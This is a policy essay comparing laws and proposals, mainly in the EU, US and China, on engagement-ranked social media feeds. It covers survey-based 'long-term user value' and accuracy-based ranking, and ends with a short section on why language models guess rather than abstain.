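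The bill defines long-term user value as outcomes that match people's "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations". Platforms must learn these preferences from settings, explicit requests, survey answers and predictions based on survey answers. Clicks, comments, likes and minutes watched are engagement data and don't qualify. An inspector would therefore check where a platform's evidence of value comes from, and wouldn't need to prove the company's intent.

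Platforms can survey users about only a tiny fraction of the posts they show, so they would have to predict the remaining answers, and the bill would still let them use watch time to do so. This loophole is smaller than it sounds, because if people regret the videos they watch longest, a model trained to predict their survey answers will learn to count long viewing against a video.

A button marked "show me fewer like this" is harder to classify. Pressing it is a deliberate request, and the bill separately requires platforms to follow users' stated preferences about what to recommend and block. But the bill also counts taps and "indications of approval or disapproval" as engagement, which platforms can't use as evidence of long-term value. A platform might therefore have to follow the request but exclude it when measuring long-term value. A state's attorney general would need to clarify this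 case by regulation, which the bill allows.

China has had binding provisions on recommendation algorithms since March 2022. Article 8 bars providers from setting up models that lead users into addiction or excessive consumption, and Article 18 bars them from using recommendations to induce internet addiction in minors. The provisions protect adults as well as children and cover systems that sort and select items as well as those that personalise. But they prohibit only an extreme form of engagement optimisation. A video app may maximise watch time as long as its users don't become addicted, so in practice a regulator has to look at the effects on users.

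The European Parliament has asked for something closer to a true ban. In November 2025 it passed a non-binding resolution calling for an end to engagement-based recommender algorithms for minors (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). The vote was 483 to 82, with 86 abstentions (European Parliament, *Protection of minors online*, 2025).

The Commission takes a milder approach in Article 10 of the KIDS Act. Recommenders must not exploit a minor's vulnerability or attention, and platforms must evaluate them with metrics for quality, safety and mental health. Recommenders must give "primary weight" to preferences that users state explicitly. Recommendations based on implicit engagement signals, such as how long a minor watched a video, must be off by default. Platforms must not use personal data from outside the service or recommend risky content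 to minors, including content that becomes risky through repetition.

"Primary weight" may achieve less than it appears to. Suppose a 16-year-old has ticked football as an interest and switched the implicit signals back on, as the words "by default" seem to allow. The platform gives 90% of the score to ticked topics and 10% to predicted watch time, each measured from 0 to 1. The watch-time predictions are invented.

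| Video | Matches ticked topic | Predicted watch time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football tactics explained | 1 | 0.3 | 0.93 |
| Fights between football fans | 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Cooking lesson | 0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The topic the teenager ticked keeps the cooking lesson out of the feed. But thousands of videos match that topic equally well, so watch time decides which of them the teenager sees first, even though it has only a tenth of the weight. A platform could avoid this by asking for more specific preferences, such as tactics but not fights, though most people won't fill in a long form.

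The default setting does more, because it removes the teenager's own watch time from the calculation. But Article 10, as Rijo describes it, concerns signals drawn from a minor's behaviour, so a platform might argue that it can still rank the football videos by how long adults watched them.

### Duties to prevent an effect

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online platforms, has no rule against engagement ranking and does not use the term "addictive design" (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Article 28 requires platforms open to minors to ensure "a high level of privacy, safety, and security" for them, but exempts micro and small companies. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to assess the risks their services create and take effective measures against them.

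These risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* finds the link to engagement in Recital 83, which mentions risks from interface design "that may stimulate behavioural addictions". Recitals are part of the law's explanatory preamble, so they help courts interpret the law but impose no duty by themselves.

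On 6 February 2026 the European Commission made a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the Digital Services Act through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender. Some of these features increase the urge to keep scrolling by continually rewarding users with new content, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* (2026). The Commission also found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It suggested remedies including phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective screen-time breaks and adapting the recommender. TikTok can contest the finding before the Commission makes a final decision.

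According to Verfassungsblog (2026), the Commission alleges that TikTok did not adequately assess and reduce the risks from these features. In principle, TikTok could therefore keep infinite scroll if it showed that its other measures worked. The field experiments on ranked feeds suggest that it would be very hard to prove that one feature harmed European teenagers, but the Commission could more easily show that a company held figures on night-time use and left them out of its risk assessment.

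In its 2026 preliminary findings against Meta, the Commission asked for a "less engagement-oriented" recommender, which directly raises the question of what the recommender should optimise for. A separate finding in April 2026 concerned under-13s getting onto Instagram and Facebook.

"Less" is a weak standard unless somebody specifies how much less and how to measure it. Facebook could claim to comply by lowering the weights on comments and shares, but Li and Gao's simulation of X suggests that new weights may barely change the order of posts. If the Commission wants a different feed, it will have to ask about the posts users see and the tests Meta uses to choose between versions, as well as the formula.

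In July 2025, the Commission published non-binding guidelines on how platforms should protect minors. They advise platforms to prioritise children's explicit choices over their behaviour when recommending posts, and to switch off features that can contribute to excessive use. They also cover age checks, reporting tools, default settings and commercial practices that can lead to unwanted spending. The European Commission (2026) planned to evaluate the guidelines within about a year because technology and social norms change quickly.

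The KIDS Act would turn some of this advice into law and shift the burden of proof to platforms. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said "it is for platforms to show they are safe by design". Under Article 28 of the DSA, a platform and a regulator can argue about whether autoplay for a 14-year-old is compatible with a high level of safety. Article 9 of the KIDS Act would settle most of that argument in advance.

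### A right to switch the system off

Some rules let users opt out of a ranking instead of restricting the ranking itself. Article 38 of the DSA requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. China's provisions require a convenient way to switch recommendations off. Australia's duty-of-care bill combines user choice with a broader duty on platforms to prevent harm.

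The newest proposal is the EU's Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission published on 11 November 2026. It is a general consumer law, and would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, online and offline. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) counts nearly twenty new obligations in its chapter on digital fairness. Among other things, it would:

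- prohibit deceptive or manipulative interfaces
- require influencers to label each advertisement
- make games show what their virtual currencies cost in real money
- restrict adverts and prices based on profiling minors.

Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

The main addition for feeds is a right to turn off addictive features (Kitson, 2026, *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*). Unlike most of the rules above, this right would also help adults.

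Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that the proposal leaves too much to users. The writer advises European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups that wants stricter rules on manipulative design. There is some evidence for the objection, since most participants in the experiment on X had been using the algorithmic feed although the chronological one was available to all. A setting that most users don't change won't do much for the average user, though some of the participants surely preferred the algorithmic feed.

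Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive and reflective preferences provides a better reason to want a switch. Someone halfway through a session they didn't intend to have finds it hard to stop, but may be able to turn off autoplay beforehand and benefit from that decision all week. This works only if the app remembers the choice and doesn't ask during a later session whether the user wants autoplay back. Article 29 of the proposal could cover such prompts, because it prohibits conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the digital fairness rules.

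Article 10 of the proposal may also restrict engagement optimisation, though less directly. It prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers or are "likely to otherwise materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that Article 3 would confirm that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". A design that manipulates someone into another half-hour of scrolling could then be unlawful, even if that person pays nothing and changes no settings. Courts would have to decide whether "interface" includes the order of the posts or only the screen around them.

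The Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the whole package could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. The share that comes from feeds is unclear.

### A feed that uses no personal data

A hypothetical video app shows how differently these rules work. It has no accounts and keeps no record of individual viewers. For each video, it stores only how many times the video was shown and the total minutes people watched. It ranks videos by minutes watched per showing, gives everyone the same order and starts the next video automatically. Suppose 1,000 showings of a cooking lesson produced 600 minutes of viewing, or 0.6 minutes per showing. A prank video that keeps promising a surprise produced 1,500 minutes from the same number of showings, or 1.5 minutes per showing, so the app ranks it higher.

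This feed optimises only for engagement and is not personalised. We assume that users upload the videos, many viewers are minors, and the app is large enough for all the rules to apply.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Effect on the invented feed |
|---|---|---|
| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Law; due to take effect around the start of 2027 | None |
| California SB 976 | Law; platforms are challenging it | None |
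| California AB 1709 | Signed September 2026; platforms are challenging it | Ends autoplay for under-16s but leaves the order alone |
| KIDS Act, Article 9 | Proposed | Ends autoplay for minors and requires breaks; may reach the order |
| KIDS Act, Article 10 | Proposed | Probably reaches the order |
| Better Feeds Model Bill | Template | None |
| China's provisions | In force since 2022 | Reaches the order if it leads to addiction |
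| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Reaches the order if the company neglects the risks |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Lets users turn off autoplay; unclear for the order |
| Australia's duty-of-care bill | Bill | Could reach the order if it causes harm |

The three American laws restrict feeds that use information about the viewer, and this feed doesn't use any. The app would also meet the DSA's requirement to offer a version without profiling, because its only version doesn't use profiling.

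The Better Feeds Model Bill doesn't cover the app either, because it applies only to platforms whose recommenders use personal data. The bill was written to replace engagement objectives, yet it exempts a feed whose only objective is engagement. A legislature could close the gap by deleting the condition, but would then have to decide how to treat a newspaper's list of most-read articles, which also ranks items by other people's behaviour and worries almost nobody. A size threshold, or an exception for lists that readers must choose to open, would probably be enough to exclude such lists.

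The strongest case for restricting the ranking itself is under Article 10 of the KIDS Act. Because the app keeps no accounts, it can't show that any viewer is over 18, so it must treat them all as minors. All the implicit signals in its totals therefore count as coming from minors. If the operator introduced age checks, it could build the totals from adult viewing alone and argue that Article 10 no longer applied to the order. Teenagers would then see the videos that adults watched longest. Article 9 might still apply to that feed, but only if someone showed that the order was intended or likely to encourage excessive use.

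The app is an extreme case, and most platforms would lose a lot of viewing if they gave everyone the same feed. But a large platform that has to stop personalising feeds for minors in New York or California will need another way to order the posts they see, and an obvious option is to rank posts by how many minutes everyone else spends watching them.

### Defining objectives or listing features

Lawmakers have a good practical reason to prefer feature bans. Anyone can open an app and see whether the next video starts by itself, but outsiders can't see a company's engagement objective or tell when it changes. A week before the KIDS Act appeared, a senior Commission official said that a list of dos and don'ts could speed up enforcement of the DSA (Brandstätter, 2026, *Online platforms could face child-safety dos and don’ts list, EU official says*). The Commission took about two years to reach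 a preliminary finding in its TikTok investigation. Enforcing a ban on autoplay for minors would not have required analysing how often they opened the app at night.

A law can also define the banned objective too narrowly or too broadly. If a law in 2018 had banned maximising time spent, Facebook could still have legally switched to "meaningful social interactions", and its feed would still have rewarded provocative posts. A ban on maximising engagement of every kind would cover even a language-learning app that tries to get people to finish more lessons.

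The usual reply is that feature lists go out of date because companies can invent variations faster than legislatures can pass laws. A ban on videos that start without user action would do little to a short-video app, where the swipe that dismisses one video also starts the next. A company could get around a ban on endless feeds by stopping the feed after fifty posts and offering a large button for fifty more.

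The Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would let it add banned interface designs by delegated act, a quicker procedure in which Parliament and the Council can object but don't have to pass a new law. At present, only the legislature can change the blacklist in this area of consumer law. Sibony and colleagues welcome the change and want it to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices. A post on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute about whether the EU treaties, which reserve a law's essential elements for the legislature, allow the Commission to extend outright prohibitions this way. The KIDS Act would give the Commission a similar power over the list of characteristics that trigger the Act's age limit.

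Some feed features change slowly. Autoplay and endless scrolling are more than ten years old and still common, so a ban on them would probably stay useful for years. Ranking formulas such as X's change much faster, so a legal list of forbidden weights would be obsolete before it took effect.

This suggests banning specific features in the interface and using a different kind of rule for ranking. The most promising ranking rules, in the Better Feeds Model Bill and Article 10 of the KIDS Act, define the permitted objective by the signals a platform may learn from. A regulator can then check whether the ranking uses minutes watched without having to prove what the company intended. The distinction between stated preferences and implicit signals should also still apply when ranking formulas change, although buttons such as "show me fewer like this" would need a ruling on which category they belong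 to.

A rule about ranking signals doesn't control how a company chooses between versions of its feed. A platform could rank posts for teenagers entirely by their stated preferences and still release whichever version produced the most visits. Article 10 would require it to measure quality, safety and mental health as well, but not to base its choice on them. The model bill would make platforms publish each year the metrics they use to judge their product teams, so outsiders could at least see whether visits were among them.

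## Replacing engagement with what users say they value

A platform that stops ranking by engagement needs a substitute objective. The model bill and Article 10 of the KIDS Act both base theirs on what users say they want. The most ambitious version of this is long-term user value, the benefit users would, on reflection, say they got from a service over weeks or months. A company has to ask some users about this and estimate how the rest would have answered, because it can't log the benefit as it logs clicks.

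### Value, satisfaction and return visits

Satisfaction in the moment is a poor guide to long-term value. Someone learning Spanish may find tonight's verb drills tedious but be glad in three months that they did them, while someone who enjoys a prank video for a minute may then forget it.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes retention from engagement. Companies measure retention by sessions or daily active users, while the paper uses "engagement" to mean actions on single items, such as clicks. The distinction is useful to engineers, but a rule about objectives should treat return visits as another engagement signal, because a company can count them without learning why users came back.

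Researchers often use return visits as a proxy for value. Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, write that defining a good long-term experience is still an open research problem, and focus on one aspect of it, whether users revisit the platform. Jonathan Stray defended a similar proxy in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, arguing that people who return over months or years are probably getting something out of the product. That is likely true of most people, but retention also counts someone who opens an app forty times a day and wishes they didn't.

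Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) treats the preferences people express through settings and controls as the best evidence of what they value. Where a platform has none, it can use the accounts people follow, survey answers, or predictions based on those answers. Followed accounts should be used with caution, because in the experiment on X the algorithm had changed whom people followed. As a check from outside the platform, the institute also proposes surveying people about whether they regret their time there or feel they have lost control of it.

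### From survey answers to a ranking score

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes surveys in Facebook's short-video feed. Every day the company picks viewing sessions at random and asks users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. Random selection matters because a small minority of users produces most likes and comments.

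Many people ignore the survey, so Meta weights the answers it gets. Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users. 100 heavy users reply, 80 of them favourably, and 20 light users reply, 8 of them favourably. The raw result is 73% favourable (88 of 120), but giving the two groups equal weight lowers it to 60%. This correction fails if the 20 light users who replied differ from the other 980 in some way the platform hasn't recorded.

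Meta then trains a small model to predict whether a person would answer favourably about a video. Its inputs include the main ranking model's predictions of what the person will do, so the system still uses engagement data as evidence of how the person would answer. When Meta's older rules classed a video as a match for someone's interests, they were right 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the new model.

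Finally, the platform adds the prediction to the ranking score. In the earlier example, the calm post scored 0.235 and the provocative post 0.600. Suppose the platform also predicts a 0.60 chance that the user would call the calm post worth their time, and a 0.30 chance for the provocative one. It multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the result to the post's old score.

| Weight on "worth my time" | Calm post | Provocative post | Ranked first |
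|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.235 | 0.600 | Provocative |
| 1 | 0.835 | 0.900 | Provocative |
| 1.5 | 1.135 | 1.050 | Calm |
| 3 | 2.035 | 1.500 | Calm |

The order changes when the weight passes 0.365/0.30, or about 1.22. This assumes that the model's predictions for the two posts differ clearly. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's actual answers. A model that weak tends to predict close to the average for every post. If it predicted 0.47 for the calm post and 0.43 for the provocative one, the weight would have to exceed 9 to change the order. A platform can therefore truthfully say that its formula includes survey predictions even when they hardly affect the order of posts.

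The new ranking also needs a long test. Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks, which can be too soon. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed whose ranking score had fewer quality terms, such as penalties for clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and passed the comparison group's by three months. Neither company was testing surveys, and both measured activity rather than value, but a survey-trained feed could easily show the same delay.

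Meta tested its Reels model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta doesn't say how long the test ran. It reports that every use of the model improved retention. Meta therefore didn't have to choose between better ratings and more visits, so the results reveal little about which of the two it is optimising for.

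### What platform staff agreed on in 2024

The paper by Cunningham and colleagues came out of a day-long workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. The participants debated 20 draft propositions in private, then published the publicly available evidence for each, much of it from leaked Facebook documents.

They agreed that engagement ranking keeps people coming back, and several platforms had found that its advantage over a roughly chronological feed lasted for months or years. In Twitter's long-running test, users with the chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. In the 2020 election experiments, a chronological feed reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. A company that replaces engagement ranking with something as crude as a chronological feed should expect losses of this kind.

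Participants also generally believed that giving weight to quality often raises long-term retention. They used "quality metric" to mean a score for the item itself, regardless of who sees it, such as how likely it is to be clickbait. Many had found that items with higher predicted engagement tend to be lower in quality, especially on politics and health. The Facebook and YouTube tests suggest that favouring quality can reduce activity on a platform at first but more than recover it later. Companies can therefore make some reforms without a lasting loss of activity, but retention is still not a safe guide, because a company that cared only about return visits would keep only the quality metrics that raised them.

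Five of the seven platforms already surveyed users about individual items. Several said at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though other models did not. The paper identifies no clear public evidence either way.

Surveys about a whole service have been much less useful for choosing between rankings. Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%. The effects of ranking changes on well-being and similar outcomes are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Answers to the questions that come closest to measuring long-term user value therefore barely change when the ranking does. Platforms instead ask about single posts, and have to assume that posts users find worthwhile individually add up to long-term value.

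### A survey question about coming back

Meta has since published some of the evidence the workshop lacked. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked people straight after a video how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". Separate groups each answered one of two older questions. The researchers collected answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025, and sampled videos people had skipped as well as those they had watched. They then tested whether the answers to each question helped a model predict if the person would return the next day.

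| Information given to the model | Survey answers | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Past behaviour only | None | 78.0% |
| Plus likelihood of returning for similar posts | 63,708 | 83.0% |
| Plus match with interests | 58,872 | 78.2% |
| Plus whether the video was worth the time | 76,263 | 78.0% |

For people with little recorded history, the question about returning raised accuracy from 73% to 76%.

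To use the answers in ranking, the researchers trained a model to estimate the chance p that a person would say they were likely to return. Videos with p above 0.76 get a fixed boost. Videos with p below 0.38 lose points in proportion to the shortfall. For example, if the penalty rate were 0.5, a video with p = 0.18 would lose 0.5 × (0.38 − 0.18) = 0.10. The rest keep their original score.

In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points, so the gain was barely distinguishable from zero. The drop in complaints was clearer, with reported content down 1.36% and "not interested" feedback down 2.6%.

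It is hard to say whether this feed pursues value or engagement, because its signal resembles a stated preference but comes from a survey question about a future visit. Someone who watches celebrity feuds every night and would love to stop can honestly answer "very likely", and the platform will boost the next video about a feud. Someone who has just learned from a video how to appeal against a parking fine may answer "unlikely" because they hope never to need such help again, and the platform will demote the video even though it saved them money.

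The study's figures give some support to this worry. Knowing whether people found a video worth their time did not improve predictions of whether they came back. That may be partly because "worth your time" is a low bar, as workshop participants had complained, so the answers don't separate good videos from very good ones. But the correlation between finding a video worth the time and intending to return also varied by subject. It averaged 0.69 for motivation, learning and DIY, and 0.51 for celebrities, technology and fashion, where the intention to return had less to do with whether people thought their time well spent.

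However, people complained less about the new feed, which is hard to explain if it only fed their habits. Whether addiction plays a part in people's intention to return is disputed. If it doesn't, that intention is also good evidence of value. Bakhshi and colleagues accept that they can't establish effects on longer-run value from next-day returns and a two-week test.

Meta could get better evidence from a holdout experiment, keeping a random group on the old ranking for six months and then asking both groups, outside the app, whether they were glad of the time they had spent on it. If people with the new ranking visited more often but were no more glad of the time they had spent, the survey question behind that ranking would have been measuring habit.

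Applying the Better Feeds Model Bill would require a ruling on whether survey answers about what users expect to do count as evidence of what they value. A platform could argue that they do because they come from a survey. But the bill defines value by people's preferences and aspirations, and an expectation is neither. A regulator could avoid the problem by requiring surveys to ask what people want to do rather than what they think they will do.

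### Controls and feeds that users choose

Controls need less guesswork than surveys because users tell the platform directly what to show, but few people use them. On most platforms represented at the workshop, at most a few percent of people used any ranking control other than following accounts. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that between one and ten percent of users had opted out of the algorithmic feed.

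Low use of an optional setting doesn't prove that people are content with the default. According to an internal Meta document quoted in a court case, only 0.72% of users hid the like counts on posts when they had to opt in. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. People's tastes can't explain this nearly fiftyfold gap, so the default must account for most of it.

Bad design also reduces the number of people who use feeds without profiling. Facebook and Instagram used to restore the profiled feed whenever a user reopened the app or moved between its sections. The Dutch group Bits of Freedom sued, and in October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to remember the user's choice and make the option easy to find, holding that having to choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue". Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, reports that Meta changed its apps for Dutch users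 in January 2026 and that an appeal court upheld the order in March, doubling the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. EDRi (2026) similarly complains that YouTube's option without profiling is counter-intuitive and difficult to access.

Fabbri leaves open whether people will use better controls once they have them, but the Dutch case offers a way to find out. Users in the Netherlands now have a switch that keeps their chosen setting and users in Belgium don't, so comparing Meta's figures for the two countries would show how much of the low uptake was due to the design. The European Commission, which invited bids in August 2025 for research on how often people use such options, could ask for these figures.

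People use controls attached to individual posts more than those buried in settings. One platform at the workshop had increased participation up to tenfold with such changes. Even a rarely used button can improve everyone's feed if the platform learns from its use. In 2022, Facebook used presses of the small X on posts to train a model that predicts dislike. Adding the prediction to the ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10%.

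Typing a request takes more effort than pressing a button. In *PILOT* (2025), a small test of several kinds of feed control, nine of ten participants used the buttons on posts and only four wrote a request in their own words, mostly because the other controls had already given them what they wanted. One participant wanted about 10% of the feed to ignore their instructions so they wouldn't miss new things. Platforms also decide what users may ask for. Bell (2026) reports in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that when Instagram extended its topic controls to the main feed in June 2026, people could not use them to get more posts from accounts they follow.

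Bluesky, a social network with more than 45 million users, goes furthest in offering choice. Anyone can build a feed there, and anyone else can adopt it. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) examined 88,302 of these feeds. About 39,000 had no likes, and only 121 had more than 1,000. The feeds had 1.32 million likes in total and the data covered 33.2 million accounts, so at most 4% of accounts had liked one. Likes are an imperfect measure of audience because people can read a feed without liking it, and Bluesky doesn't publish the number of readers. Still, most of these feeds clearly have very small audiences. Unpaid hobbyists run nearly all of them, usually selecting posts by keyword, and Zhou and colleagues found that they get little feedback on what their readers want.

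Most people will keep the default feed, so a rule meant to protect them has to say what that feed should optimise for.

### Objections to relying on what users say

Few people answer surveys, and a model trained on the answers may work well for cat videos and badly for politics. Several platforms at the workshop reported such differences. Platforms can fix this by collecting more answers where the predictions are worst, which costs money and annoys users but isn't technically difficult. Surveying a random sample is harder to manipulate than likes or reports, which organised groups use to push posts up or down.

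People may also describe themselves as they would like to be. Ravi Iyer, in the same interview with Hendrix, distinguished what people want from what they "want to want". Someone may ask for documentaries and then skip every one of them. If the platform follows the survey alone, that person will probably leave, so it makes sense to monitor return visits as a warning sign without trying to maximise them. But the person may sincerely be trying to change a habit, and a feed that offers a few good documentaries gives them a chance to do it.

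The wording of the question is a more serious weakness. Workshop participants got different answers depending on whether they asked if a post made the user angry or if it would make people angry. They also found that people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, and YouTube once offered options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" to spread the answers out. A company can exploit the effect of wording by trying questions until one supports the ranking it already wanted. Former employees have said that Facebook chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. That use was benign, but a company could just as easily search for a question that favours long sessions. This is a reason to make platforms disclose the questions they use.

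Another fear is that people will choose only opinions they share. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds. Their feeds resembled the engagement-maximising feed even less than random ones did, yet contained a similar amount of material from across the political divide. They chose from a small, fixed pool of stories, so people choosing from the whole internet might behave differently.

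People can sincerely value content that harms others, and this objection to relying on stated preferences has no good answer. In the Twitter audit, the timeline built from stated preferences cut hostility towards the reader's own side but not towards the other side. Surveys may still help on average. In 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12% in 15 days. But a user who distrusts vaccines may say, after careful thought, that a false video about them was worth watching, and a model that predicts this user's answers perfectly will recommend another. Asking whether the video was good for the world wouldn't help, because that user would say yes.

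## Replacing engagement with accuracy

A platform that recommends accurate material would not recommend a false video about vaccines, even to someone who thinks it is worth watching. Accuracy is therefore an obvious substitute objective for health, elections and other subjects where one person's false belief can harm others. But "accuracy" can mean several things, and a company can satisfy one meaning while failing another.

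### Four meanings of accuracy

A rule about accuracy could require any of the following:

- **True claims:** each statement in a post or answer is correct.
- **Reliable sources:** the publisher usually gets its facts right and corrects its mistakes.
- **A fair overall picture:** everything a person sees on a subject, taken together, leaves them with roughly correct beliefs.
- **Calibration:** a system's confidence matches its chance of being right, so it admits when it doesn't know.

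In early 2021 the Chicago Tribune ran a story about a "healthy" doctor who had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The claim was true, the newspaper was reputable, and the headline made clear that health officials were still investigating the cause. The story became the most viewed link on Facebook in the United States that quarter. Readers who saw it without figures on the millions of people vaccinated safely could easily have got an exaggerated idea of the danger.

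Unreliable sources can also make true claims. An anonymous account that mostly spreads rumours may post the correct closing time of a polling station. A chatbot that correctly guesses a stranger's birthday has made a true claim, but it isn't calibrated if it sounded certain.

In 2024 Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated in the journal *Science* how vaccine-related links on Facebook had affected Americans' willingness to be vaccinated. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation reduced willingness more per view, but relatively few people saw them. Unflagged links that encouraged doubt, including stories about rare deaths, had 46 times the total effect. The researchers predicted intentions from survey experiments and did not observe vaccinations, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Still, a rule that covered only false claims would probably have missed most of the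 harm.

A fair overall picture is the hardest of the four to measure, because no single post contains it. At the end of a holdout experiment, a platform could ask both groups factual questions, such as how common serious side effects are. Researchers did something similar in 2020, when they removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds and tested what participants knew about the news.

### Ranking by fact-checks and by source

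A platform can rank by fact-checks by sending doubtful posts to professional fact-checkers and lowering the score of posts they judge false. Facebook did this in the United States for about eight years, until 2025. The method is precise but slow. Suppose a false post would get 100,000 views, 80,000 of them in its first two days, and the verdict arrives at the end of the second day. If the platform then prevents 80% of the remaining 20,000 views, the post loses 16,000 views, or 16% of the total.

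A source score works faster because the platform rates the publisher before the post exists. But like a predicted survey answer, it changes the order of posts only if its weight is large enough. If the calm post in the earlier example came from a publisher with a quality score of 0.9 and the provocative post from one with 0.2, the weight would have to exceed about 0.52 for the calm post to rank above the provocative one.

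Source scores are also crude. They penalise a careful story from an unreliable outlet and let through a mistake from a reliable one. They don't help with posts by ordinary users, who have no publishing record.

Someone must also produce the scores. In 2019, psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether the public could do this. They asked nearly 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites. Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but both groups trusted them more than hyperpartisan sites and sites that published invented stories. When the two parties were weighted equally, the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

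The crowd did well partly because people distrust sites they have never heard of. Ratings became much less useful when Pennycook and Rand counted only people who knew the site. That distrust lowers the ratings of fake news sites, but it would also lower those of a serious new local paper. The participants also had no reason to lie. If their ratings decided which outlets got traffic, publishers would urge loyal readers to vote, so a platform would need to choose its raters at random, as it does for surveys.

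### Facebook's quality scores after the 2020 election

Facebook already had an internal score of this kind, "news ecosystem quality" (N.E.Q.), which rated publishers on signals of journalistic quality. It normally had little effect on the feed. Several days after the November 2020 election, as false claims about the vote spread, staff proposed giving the score more weight and Zuckerberg agreed, according to the New York Times report quoted in Pixel Envy's *After the U.S. Election, Facebook Adjusted Its News Feed to Show News*. Employees told the newspaper that CNN, NPR and The New York Times itself became far more visible, while the right-wing site Breitbart and the left-wing page Occupy Democrats became less visible.

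Outsiders couldn't see how often people viewed each post, but they could count reactions, comments and shares. *Facebook reportedly tweaked its algorithm but it failed to decrease engagement* (Gogarty, 2020), written for the left-leaning watchdog Media Matters, compares these counts for 1,773 political pages in the 20 days before the election and the 20 days after it.

| Pages | Change in interactions |
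|---|---|
| Right-leaning pages | −6% |
| Nonaligned pages | +15% |
| Left-leaning pages | +16% |
| CNN, leaving out 7 November | +30% |
| Breitbart, leaving out 7 November | −13% |
| Occupy Democrats, leaving out 7 November | −30% |

(On 7 November news organisations called the election for Joe Biden, and CNN alone had nearly 5 million interactions.)

Gogarty concluded that the change hadn't worked because right-leaning pages still had more interactions than either of the other groups, which is a demanding standard for a temporary adjustment. Occupy Democrats lost interactions while left-leaning pages as a whole gained them, as one would expect if Facebook had demoted hyperpartisan pages on both sides. However, interactions per post rose by 9% for both Breitbart and Occupy Democrats, so they may have lost interactions overall because they posted less.

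The figures are inconclusive because a post can lose many casual viewers while keeping the fans who comment, the comparison has no control group, and an election result changes what people want to discuss. The later estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around the election is better evidence that Facebook's emergency settings had an effect. But those settings included other changes, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of the quality scores.

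Facebook soon reversed the change, Deccan Herald reported. A spokesman quoted by Input called the change a temporary measure to limit inaccurate claims about the election. Facebook therefore could not learn how users would respond to it over a year or two. Its two-year test of other quality terms suggests that the company might have kept the scores without losing users.

### When a chatbot should answer

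Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess when they don't know an answer partly because developers reward guessing. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores at least as well as one that answers "I don't know" when unsure. Of the ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

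They propose a penalty for mistakes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c = p − c(1 − p)

Answering beats declining when this is above zero, which means when p is greater than c/(1 + c).

| Penalty c | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
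|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

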